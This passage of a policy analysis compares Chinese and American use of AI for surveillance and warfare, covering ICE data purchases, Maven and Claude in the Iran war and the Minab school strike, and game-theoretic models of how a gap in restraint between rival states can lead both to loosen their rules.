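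Politically motivated police contracts also made firms more likely to export. Firms that won them were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms that won other government contracts in areas with unrest. Exports were rare, though, and the firms in the study made only 176 export deals in total.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) examines which countries buy surveillance AI. China exports substantially more of it than any other country. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import the technology and to buy it from China, especially after unrest at home. An earlier version of the paper found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States.

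The importing countries' political institutions also tended to decline around the time of the purchases. But a government that has decided to crush its opponents may buy cameras and weaken the courts as part of the same plan, so the cameras need not have caused the decline. The difference between Chinese and American exports also has several possible explanations. Chinese suppliers may be cheaper, or an autocrat may fear that Washington would stop an American company from supplying him after a massacre.

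American companies have sometimes been linked to repression. Thermo Fisher Scientific, for example, supplied some of the DNA sequencers that police in Xinjiang used while building up their capacity to process residents' DNA. It announced in February 2019 that it would stop, more than a year after Human Rights Watch reported on the DNA collection.

### Immigration enforcement and purchased data in the United States

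American agencies also use AI to find and identify people, and the Trump administration has expanded this use since 2025, especially in immigration enforcement. In April 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, software that helps the agency choose whom to deport and track who has left.

ICE agents also use Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from a photograph taken in the street. The technology news site 404 Media reported, based on a government document, that people cannot refuse a scan and that the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of US citizens. In January 2026, Illinois and Chicago sued the federal government over its immigration operations and said in their complaint that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times.

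Mistakes by such an app can be serious. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE had told his staff that it treated a match as "definitive". An officer could then ignore a birth certificate showing the person was American. 404 Media reported that the app had given two different names for the same woman.

The government has also targeted people for their political speech. In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department planned to revoke the visas of foreign students who appeared to support Hamas, using AI to search their social media accounts. That September, a federal judge in Boston ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian speech. The trial evidence was mostly about human analysts, who had searched through thousands of names from an activist website, but AI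 could make such searches much cheaper.

Federal agencies can also buy information that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. Agencies have argued that the ruling does not apply to location data that brokers sell. In 2023, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of the department's agencies, including ICE, had broken privacy rules when they used such data. One employee had used it to track colleagues. In September 2025, ICE again bought access to a tool that draws on location data from hundreds of millions of phones, according to 404 Media.

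### What American law has stopped

American courts have ended some surveillance programmes. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's use of aircraft to record movements across the city, because police could use the recordings to reconstruct people's lives without a warrant. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false face match. The settlement he won bars the city's police from arresting anyone on the basis of a face-recognition result alone, but it came more than four years later, in 2024.

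Different judges can also reach opposite results. In May 2025, a federal judge in Washington refused to block an agreement under which the IRS would give ICE the addresses of suspected immigration offenders. In November, another judge in the same court halted the sharing, but the IRS had already given ICE about 47,000 addresses.

Congress has done less. In April 2024, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying data to avoid a warrant. The Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Montana passed a similar law for its own agencies in 2025, but a state law cannot bind a federal agency such as ICE.

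Local bans have a mixed record. San Francisco became the first American city to ban police use of face recognition in 2019, and more than a dozen others have since banned or restricted it. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin got around their cities' bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that police in New Orleans had received live face-recognition alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras, although a city ordinance allowed only searches for particular suspects in violent crimes. The police chief had paused the alerts shortly before the article appeared.

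### How the cases compare

Xinjiang needs its own column in a comparison, because the rest of China has not experienced anything as severe.

| | Xinjiang, about 2017 to 2019 | Rest of China | United States, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | The whole population under watch, with up to a million people in camps | Cameras and police databases nationwide, with less intrusive checks | Purchased data covers much of the country; street face scans are mostly for immigration enforcement |
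| Main targets | Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims | Criminal suspects, protesters and online critics | Suspected immigration offenders, plus some foreign critics of US policy |
| Legal remedy | None that worked | Occasional lawsuits, with unclear results | Lawsuits sometimes stop a programme or win damages, often late |
| How the public finds out | Leaks, former residents and a copy of the app | Procurement records and leaks | Court filings, official inspections, the press and leaks |

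The number of cameras explains little of the difference in surveillance and repression between the two countries. The market research firm IHS Markit estimated that in 2018 China had one surveillance camera for about every four people, and the United States had nearly as many per person. But shops and homeowners run most American cameras, and no single police system connects them all.

ICE was holding roughly 70,000 people in early 2026, most of them because it accused them of breaking immigration law. A person wrongly detained may lose a job or spend weeks apart from their children, but detainees could at least ask a judge to review their detention. In Xinjiang, officials sent people to camps without a lawyer or a trial, for acts that were not crimes under Chinese law.

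The United States has released many documents about its own mistakes and China has released few, so counting known abuses would make American surveillance look worse, compared with China's, than it is.

### Restraint or political purpose

Weak national laws alone do not explain the mass repression in Xinjiang, because Shanghai has the same privacy laws, courts and ruling party but did not see repression on that scale. The difference was that the Party had decided to remake Xinjiang's Muslim society and treated ordinary religious life as a security threat. *AI-tocracy* similarly finds that police forces under the same national laws bought more AI where they faced more unrest.

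Stricter written rules might not have limited the surveillance, since Human Rights Watch concluded that many, and perhaps all, of the practices it found already appeared to violate Chinese law. The law went unenforced because no court, newspaper or legislature could challenge the Party's campaign.

The government's purpose seems to matter in the United States too. Federal privacy law hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but surveillance of immigrants expanded after a president who had promised mass deportations took office. Under these restraints, some judges blocked parts of the programme, states sued and reporters obtained internal documents, but much of the surveillance continued.

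This comparison may understate the effect of restraints, because there is no record of programmes that officials never attempted. A president who wanted a platform like Xinjiang's would need money from Congress and the cooperation of many state governments, and would expect immediate lawsuits. Officials may have dropped less extreme ideas for the same reasons. Restraints can also shape leaders' aims over time, since politicians who expect to lose in court or at the next election have less reason to plan a crackdown.

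*The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) warns that AI policing could push democracies towards authoritarianism, and argues that courts and lawmakers could prevent this. Restricting the use of purchased data is one place to start, since this data could be used for the kind of mass surveillance that Anthropic tried to exclude from its Pentagon contract.

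## Whether weaker restraints speed military deployment

On the public evidence, the PLA is not ahead of the United States in deploying military AI. American forces used AI to help select targets in a war in 2026, while the PLA has shown its newest systems only in parades, tests and exercises. If weaker restraints speed deployment, and the PLA is the less restrained of the two, it should be ahead. But the two militaries differ in much more than their rules, so this comparison does not prove that restraints haven't slowed the United States.

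### Obstacles that Chinese experts named from 2020 to 2022

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a CSET study, examined what Chinese defence experts thought was holding the PLA back. Bresnick read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed barriers to developing or fielding it. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, defence industry staff wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The rest came from other authors or gave no affiliation.

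The experts described several technical problems:

- **Data:** China had not fought a war for over four decades, so it had little combat data for training AI. Exercises were milder than real fighting, and some units still kept records on paper.
- **Testing:** The PLA lacked agreed standards for testing intelligent weapons, and nobody could test a weapon in every situation it might meet.
- **Networks:** Jamming could cut a drone's link to its operator, and hackers could tamper with algorithms or training data.
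- **Sensors:** Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones, especially under water.
- **Trust:** Commanders could not see why an AI system recommended an action, and an unreliable weapon might hit civilians or friendly troops.

Most of the experts believed the United States was ahead. Researchers at Tsinghua University wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy", though Bresnick thought this might be an overstatement.

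The articles describe the PLA before the current generation of language models, and many were written by people with no access to secret programmes. Criticising the PLA can damage a career in China, so Bresnick treated a call to develop some technology as a sign that the PLA was weak in it. This method may exaggerate the PLA's problems, because an expert can ask for better sensors when the existing ones are adequate.

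The list does not include legal and ethical reviews, but this does not show that the PLA had none, because Bresnick limited his analysis to technology, standards and testing. His findings on testing suggest that fewer rules do not always mean faster deployment. The experts wanted stricter standards, partly because soldiers would be reluctant to use poorly tested weapons.

Stokes told a US congressional commission in February 2024 that no PLA weapon then appeared to have "meaningful levels of autonomy enabled by AI" (*Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, 2024). He listed foreign technology controls, a shortage of skilled staff, a divided military bureaucracy and corruption among the factors that might slow China down.

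### What had changed by 2026

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND paper published in March, reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025, taken from 16 journals and from Chinese state and military media. Most of the research concerned the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. PLA researchers were working on software to recognise small targets, plan the paths of drone swarms and predict an enemy drone's next move.

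The clearest progress was in logistics, where local units of the PLA's army, navy and air force reported using AI to manage warehouses. Wang and colleagues also found many reports of AI in education and simulated training. In April 2024 the PLA created an Information Support Force to build and run its networks, which Bresnick's experts had described as one of its weaknesses.

Researchers still complained that they had too little real-world data, particularly from under water and from complex air combat, and they were trying to improve the links between drones. They had also begun to worry about language models generating false information, and about officers who know too little about AI to question its advice.

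In PLA publications, Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussions of using AI to speed up battlefield decisions or make drones work together. They found no concrete applications or published results. However, they could read only the abstracts of many articles, and the PLA has good reason to keep its best systems out of journals. Their finding shows that there is little public evidence of deployment, but it doesn't rule deployment out.

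The RAND paper also reports little PLA research on the risk that AI could escalate a conflict, whereas most of the writers Bresnick cited thought the technology could endanger stability. Bresnick searched for articles that paired AI with terms such as "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", so he was bound to find writers who worried about escalation, while Wang and colleagues read mostly technical journals. The difference between their findings therefore does not show that the PLA became less cautious.

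### What each military has fielded

Military AI can be a plan, a purchase, a prototype or a system in daily use, and news reports often don't distinguish between these. The table separates them, using information that was public in early December 2026.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Announced or displayed | A new Autonomous Warfare Command | "Unmanned intelligent forces" in the September 2025 parade |
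| Bought or sought | The Maven targeting system, under a $1.3 billion contract; small drones under Replicator | AI software and robots in PLA tenders |
| Tested or exercised | Mock dogfights between an AI-flown fighter and a crewed one | A swarm of more than 200 drones; AI-assisted artillery |
| In routine use | Maven, for intelligence and planning | Warehouse management and training |
| Used in combat | Maven and the Claude language model in Iran; Claude reportedly in Venezuela | None known |

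According to news reports, the American Replicator program had delivered hundreds of systems, rather than the planned thousands, by its deadline in August 2025.

The evidence on Chinese swarms comes largely from the Chinese state. In January 2026 state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology had tested software that let one operator control more than 200 drones. The drones could reportedly fly in formation and divide up reconnaissance tasks. The broadcast is reasonable evidence that the software works in a demonstration, but it does not show that a swarm would survive jamming or that ordinary units have one. Wang and colleagues regard swarms as a field the PLA is still developing.

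A parade is even weaker evidence. It shows that a vehicle exists, but, as Stokes pointed out, a drone may depend on a remote operator for everything it does.

Decision support is even harder to observe because it consists mostly of software. Stokes cited a 2023 news report that the PLA had tested an AI system to help aim artillery. The PLA's more recent requests for targeting and command prototypes do not show that the products work or that officers use them.

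Some evidence suggests that the PLA wants to use Chinese commercial language models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen PLA tenders that year referred to models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The tenders show only what the PLA wants to buy, and Norinco and the researchers were describing their own products, so none of this shows that a combat unit relies on DeepSeek.

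DeepSeek publishes many of its models for anyone to download, so the PLA can run them on its own computers without the company's help. DeepSeek therefore has no practical way to refuse as Anthropic did. The Pentagon can also run open models, including Chinese ones, though it has preferred to buy from American companies.

### American operations in Venezuela and Iran

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Claude, through Palantir's software, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Claude's role in the raid is not publicly known. The model may have helped choose where to strike, or it may have summarised documents. Venezuelan officials reported dozens of deaths, but no public evidence connects any of them to AI.

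Much more is known about the use of AI in the war on Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven, which grew out of the project that Google left in 2018, combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one program. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February.

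Reports differ on how much Claude contributed. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) described Claude as ranking targets by importance and drafting a legal justification for each strike. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process large amounts of information while people kept final authority over what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that no available reporting shows an AI system choosing a target independently.

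A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Each target may have received more attention than that, because many people worked at once and planners had probably prepared many of the targets beforehand. But nobody could have investigated every site from scratch that day, so the quality of the earlier work mattered a great deal.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Other counts are as high as about 180. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that had once been part of the base. A wall had separated the school from the base for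 about ten years, and the school had its own website.

Officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database, which still listed the school as a military facility. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the officials also blamed cuts in the staff who protect civilians and the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to check targets. Some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on AI, expecting Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

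Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials made a similar argument in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Their account is compatible with the inquiry's reported findings. People failed to correct the database, and others may have been less likely to notice the mistake because they trusted the software to catch it.

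In July, three sources gave CNN a more damaging account, which The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarised. They said that senior officials ignored repeated alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that staff wrongly waited for a warning from Maven, unless the alerts appeared in a different system or never reached the people who approved the strike.

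The inquiry's full findings are not public. Cooper said in May that it was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had still not directly accepted blame. In October, Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November elections, though a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. Draft bills in both houses of Congress would force the report's release. A UN-backed fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and elsewhere.

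If the leaked accounts are right, officials skipped a check of old intelligence because it would have slowed the opening attack. That supports part of the argument that restraints slow military operations. But the time they saved on this target had no military value, because the missiles hit a school.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced that he wanted to create an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026), it would be the twelfth combatant command, a type of headquarters that directs forces from several services. A four-star officer would lead it and bring together drone programmes now scattered across the armed forces.

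The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet, and creating it requires legislation. Vincent obtained a memorandum of 30 November that sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin limited operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon is to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. If Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memorandum.

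The memorandum describes the command's mission as building and using large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. These could include drones that a person steers throughout, so the command would not necessarily give weapons more freedom to choose targets, despite its name. Pentagon leaders propose a new headquarters, new career paths for robotics specialists and new purchasing powers. These changes would mainly address bureaucracy, which suggests that the leaders think it slows them down more than ethical restraints do.

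### Other causes of speed

American forces have had wars in which to use AI, but the PLA has not. Combat gives a military a reason to field systems quickly and data to improve them. The difference in combat use, shown in the last row of the table, therefore reflects each government's decisions about war at least as much as its rules on AI.

The United States also spends more on its military, an estimated $997 billion in 2024 against China's $314 billion, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. These totals do not show how much either country spent on AI. They also overstate the real difference, because wages are often lower and equipment cheaper in China.

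American export controls have limited China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. Advanced chips matter most for training large models and running them for many users. A drone that only has to recognise a tank can use much simpler chips, so the controls may delay a Chinese equivalent of Maven more than they delay armed drones.

China's lead in cheap drones gives it a manufacturing advantage, and Wang and colleagues expect the PLA to draw on the country's commercial drone and driverless-vehicle industries. The United States could lose a future war that depends on replacing thousands of drones a week, even if it is ahead in software.

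Command culture could speed or slow the PLA's adoption of AI. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Distrust of such officers may lead the PLA to adopt AI advisers faster. But an officer who cannot judge a situation will also struggle to notice when the AI's assessment is wrong, and PLA authors say that users of these systems need much more training.

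Some limits come from the technology, so they affect both sides and would remain if legal reviews were removed. Wang and colleagues argue that current AI is well suited to finding and classifying targets but does not understand the physical and social world well enough to make many tactical decisions. Even at the easier tasks it can be mediocre. Military Times reported that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, and Bloomberg had reported in 2024 that human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time when looking for tanks.

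### How long legal and ethical review takes

No known public study measures how long legal and ethical reviews take in both militaries. The existing American figures measure very different things. Hegseth's September memorandum gives lawyers ten days to review defences against drones, which is a target rather than a record of past reviews. Some American pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for clearance, but those decisions involved more than legal questions.

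A ten-day legal review adds very little time to a missile program that takes ten years. It matters more for a small drone whose makers change its software every few weeks to get around new jamming. If each change needed another ten-day review, the reviews could take up a large part of the drone's useful life. The total delay therefore depends heavily on how often a weapon needs review.

AI is also changing how long the legal work takes. If Claude drafts a justification for each strike, as Military Times reported, a lawyer may need only minutes to approve it. But the draft's reliability depends on the records behind it. A model that relied on the outdated database entry for Minab could have written a competent legal case for attacking a naval base, and a lawyer in a hurry might not have discovered that the site was a school.

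The same technology can also speed up the checking of targets. A source told Bloomberg that after the strike, Palantir built tools that recheck the intelligence on a target and flag inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed. If the tools work, they could reduce the conflict between care and speed, but they would still need good data and commanders who pay attention to the warnings.

No comparable figures exist for the PLA. If the PLA Navy scholar who complained in 2010 about the lack of weapons reviews was right, reviews took up little time then. But political approval can also be slow, and an officer may wait as long for permission from a distant headquarters as for permission from a lawyer.

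### What a comparison of two countries can show

The evidence counts against the strongest version of the claim, that weak restraints are enough to put a military ahead. The PLA's rules are secret, but it has not visibly overtaken the United States. The Pentagon has also used AI in combat under strict published rules. In February 2024, when the Biden administration's policies were in force, an American official told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

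The evidence does not refute the weaker claim that the United States would have moved faster with fewer restraints. A country with more restraints can still deploy AI faster than a rival that is slowed by other problems. The much larger use of AI in Iran came after Hegseth had begun removing barriers, which is consistent with looser rules speeding deployment. But the models had also improved by then, and the war was far bigger than the 2024 strikes, so it is impossible to say how much the looser rules contributed.

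More facts about China will not settle whether weaker restraints speed deployment, because the comparison covers only two countries, and they differ in dozens of ways. Nobody outside the PLA knows how restrained it is, so the supposed cause, weaker restraint, is as uncertain as the effect, faster deployment.

Comparisons within one military would be more informative. Directive 3000.09 exempts some defensive weapons from senior review. If these weapons regularly reached American troops much sooner than equally complex weapons that needed the review, that would be good evidence that the review causes delay. The Pentagon could make this comparison from its own records, but it does not publish the dates on which weapons enter and leave review.

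## Whether a restraint gap leads both states to loosen their rules

A government may drop its own rules if it believes that its rival has no rules and benefits from that, even without proof that loose rules speed deployment. If China and the United States each believe this about the other, both could abandon limits they would rather keep, even if neither is actually less restrained than the other.

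### A game with two states

A simple game shows when a restraint gap can lead both states to loosen their rules. Suppose China and the United States each decide whether to restrain or loosen one use of AI, such as letting drones choose targets, without knowing what the other will decide. The numbers are invented for illustration and represent how well each state does.

| | China restrains | China loosens |
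|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 − c |
| **United States loosens** | US 4 − c, China 0 | US 2 − c, China 2 − c |

A state that loosens alone gains a military edge worth 4 and leaves its rival with 0. If both loosen, neither has an edge and a crisis between them is harder to control, so each gets 2 rather than 3. The letter c stands for the harm a state does to itself by loosening, through accidents with its own weapons and lost trust among its soldiers, allies and suppliers.

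If China restrains, the United States gets 3 by restraining and 4 − c by loosening, so loosening is better when c is below 1. If China loosens, the United States gets 0 by restraining and 2 − c by loosening, so loosening is better when c is below 2. China faces the same choice. The outcome therefore depends on c:

- When c is below 1, loosening is best whatever the rival does. If c is 0.5, for example, both states loosen and get 1.5 each, although both would have had 3 under mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.
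- When c is above 2, restraint is best whatever the rival does.
- When c is between 1 and 2, each state does best by matching its rival.

In the middle range, a state has to guess what the other will do. Let p be the probability the United States assigns to China restraining. Restraint has a payoff of 3 if China restrains and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 3p. The expected payoff of loosening is (4 − c)p + (2 − c)(1 − p), which simplifies to 2 − c + 2p. Restraint is the better choice when p is greater than 2 − c. If c is 1.5, the United States should restrain only if it thinks China is more likely than not to do the same.

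Suppose that c is 1.5 and China does intend to restrain, but American officials put the chance at only 30 per cent. They would value restraint at 0.9 and loosening at 1.1, so they would loosen. If new information convinced them that the chance was 60 per cent, they would value restraint at 1.8 and loosening at 1.7, so they would keep the rule. A mistaken belief about the rival can cause loosening only in this middle range of c, because outside it the best decision is the same whatever the rival does.

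A government can also be wrong about c. If its AI weapons fail more often than it expects, it may drop a rule that it should have kept whatever China did. Better testing might correct that mistake, but better intelligence about China would not.

### How the game fits the three views

People who think American restraint gives China an advantage believe, in effect, that c is below 1 for the rules they want to drop. For instance, letting a ship's guns fire at incoming missiles without a person's approval may cause few accidents and save the crew. Given that belief, their advice to loosen the rules follows from the game. But the game also implies that both states would gain from a limit that neither could secretly break. NSCAI, the congressional advisory commission, did not think such a limit was available because it expected Chinese promises to be "empty".

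Those who see restraint as an advantage believe that c is above 2 for testing, training and other rules that make weapons work. In their view, a military that skips these steps ends up with weapons that fail, so the Pentagon would have no reason to copy lax Chinese rules.

If China is restrained by other means, the two states may face different costs. For China, c includes the danger that a weapon out of contact with Beijing starts a war the Party did not choose. Suppose this raises China's cost to 2.5 while the American cost is 1.5. China will then keep its restraints whatever it expects the United States to do. If American officials understood this, they would keep theirs too, and each state would get 3. But if they saw no published Chinese rules and concluded that China had no limits, they might loosen their own. The United States would then get 2.5 and China 0. Both states would therefore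 benefit if American officials understood how the Party controls its army.

### What the race model adds

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a related problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, but more safety slows it down. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of being safe. If the AI is not safe, a disaster ruins everyone.

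The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. At 0, the team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and at 1, it considers the rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could cut its own to just under 0.3 and win. The rival would accept the high risk of disaster because it considers the leader's victory just as bad as a disaster. The leader is secure only if it cuts its safety level to 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. In general, the highest safety level at which the leader is secure equals its lead divided by enmity, up to the maximum of 1. If enmity fell to 0.5, that level would rise to 0.4 and the risk would fall to 60 per cent.

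In the two-state game, c falls only on the state that loosens. The race model adds a disaster that also hits the rival, so a state that considers only its own losses will take too much risk. Using this model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. This is consistent with the two-state game, where information about a rival's restraint can help. An American official who learns that China tests its drones carefully may feel less pressure, while one who learns that China has nearly caught up may take more risks.

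The model fits a contest to build the most powerful AI better than it fits most military rules. Trump seemed to have such a contest in mind on 20 November 2026, when he said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's name for AI, "super intelligence" (Frudd, 2026, in *Bessent*). But competition over targeting systems or drone swarms has no point at which one side wins outright. The United States used the Maven targeting system in combat first, and China can still build its own, so neither side has to abandon safety for fear of losing everything at once.

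### American texts that cite rivals

The best evidence that a restraint gap causes loosening would be an official text that relaxes a particular rule and cites the rival's looser rules as the reason. No public American text does this, but several come close.

One example is the revised targeting doctrine that Bloomberg revealed in June 2026, in a report carried by NDTV. It warns that adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems," which makes a rival's conduct a possible reason to remove people from the targeting process.

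However, the warning is a forecast in a new chapter on the future of targeting. Approval of autonomous weapons still depends on Directive 3000.09, and the doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. An appendix adds that automation is "not a replacement for human thinking" and that commanders remain responsible for following the law of war.

The warning also does not depend on a restraint gap. If China kept a person in charge of every weapon but could find and strike targets in seconds, American planners might still conclude that they needed faster machines. The doctrine is therefore good evidence that a rival's speed can lead a state to loosen its rules, but weaker evidence that a rival's lack of restraint can.

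General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made a similar point about capability in September 2026. He told American forces to assume that autonomous systems would hunt them and that enemies would jam them and track them in real time (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). A commander could respond with better camouflage or more interceptors without changing the rules on AI.

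NSPM-11 comes closer to citing a restraint gap, since it both orders a revision of Directive 3000.09 and claims that America's competitors neglect human oversight. If the Pentagon publishes a looser directive and cites that claim as a reason, the directive will be the clearest American example of a restraint gap leading to looser rules.

Trump has warned that broad restraints on AI could give China an advantage, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. That is a reason not to adopt new rules. If the technology is advancing, not adopting them can weaken restraint as much as repealing old ones.

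### Chinese texts that cite the United States

Chinese officials also refer to American conduct, but no known public Chinese text uses it to justify looser rules for the PLA. In September 2026, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that AI had moved from a supporting to a key role on the battlefield, and cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. As The Straits Times reported it, Chen was describing how war had changed and did not call for fewer limits, though a reader could take his description as a reason for China to hurry.

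In public, Chinese diplomats and military spokesmen have mostly cited American conduct as an argument for restraint, as Jiang Bin did in March. Shen Jian, the disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June that military AI could cause miscalculation and that weapons should stay under human control. China benefits from these statements whether or not the PLA follows them, because they make the United States look like the state breaking a norm.

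The Central Military Commission doesn't publish its rules on autonomous weapons. If it relaxed one because of the Iran war, the explanation would probably appear in a classified order, so the lack of a public Chinese text does not show that the PLA has ignored American loosening. The public record is much better evidence of whether the United States is loosening its rules in response to China than of whether China is responding to American loosening.

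### Causes at home

Much of the American loosening has little to do with China. The Arms Control Association noted that Hegseth's 9 January order to accept only contracts for "any lawful use" implied that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints. The order and the dispute with Anthropic that followed were about how much say an American supplier should have in how the Pentagon uses its AI. The Pentagon might have wanted the same term even if China had no AI industry.

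The change of president also matters. Biden's Pentagon also saw China as its main rival, yet it reissued Directive 3000.09 in 2023 and promoted responsible use as an advantage. Under Trump, the Pentagon began removing what it called barriers. If the rivalry alone determined the rules, the two administrations should have behaved more alike. The comparison is imperfect because AI and Chinese weapons both improved in the meantime. The Joint Staff also described the targeting doctrine as the result of a "multi-year process", which suggests that some of the work began before Trump returned to office.

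Money is another motive for loosening rules. Frudd reported that after the November summit in China, Trump told Fox News he could accept "reasonable" AI rules but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Investors and AI companies would have reason to oppose costly rules even without a military competitor, although mentioning China may help them win the argument.

Domestic politics can also tighten the rules. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills, one on human responsibility for defence systems and another on maintaining soldiers' own skills as AI spreads. Neither had passed by late November. The Democrats' election victory that month could still make American rules stricter, even if China's did not change.

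China has its own reasons for wanting military AI. Stokes (2024) describes AI as central to Chinese leaders' plans to modernise the PLA. The Party also distrusts its officers, and software could help leaders supervise or bypass them. Both reasons would remain even if the United States were more restrained.

### The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their official summaries. It was the first time China and the United States had publicly accepted the same limit on military AI.

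In the game, c is very large here. A false alarm that led a machine to launch a nuclear missile could destroy the country that built the machine, so each government has reason to refuse to give machines that power, whatever the other does. The agreement is therefore easy to keep, but it may have changed little. Its main value could be reassurance, since a U.S. president who hears that Chinese missiles are on alert has less reason to fear that software controls them.

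The agreement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so each side can still use AI to analyse satellite images, detect launches or advise a president who has ten minutes to respond. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of using more AI in and around their nuclear systems. A person would still make the final choice, but might base it on an AI warning that nobody had time to check.

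Either leader can abandon the statement because it is not a treaty. Guerra (2025) proposed that Congress write a requirement for human control into federal law. The Senate committee's ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon would enact part of that requirement, but it would bind only the United States.

### Votes at the United Nations and summit declarations

American diplomats moved away from common limits between 2023 and 2026. In November 2023, the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5. The United States voted for it and China was one of eight states that abstained, according to the United Nations. The resolution mainly asked for governments' views, so supporting it did not restrict the Pentagon.

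Two years later, the United States and Russia opposed two other resolutions on military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the committee approved a general resolution on AI and international security by 166 votes to 5. The United States had voted for an earlier version in 2024. The other resolution, which Mexico proposed, concerned AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. France and Britain also voted against it, according to the United Nations, but China did not.

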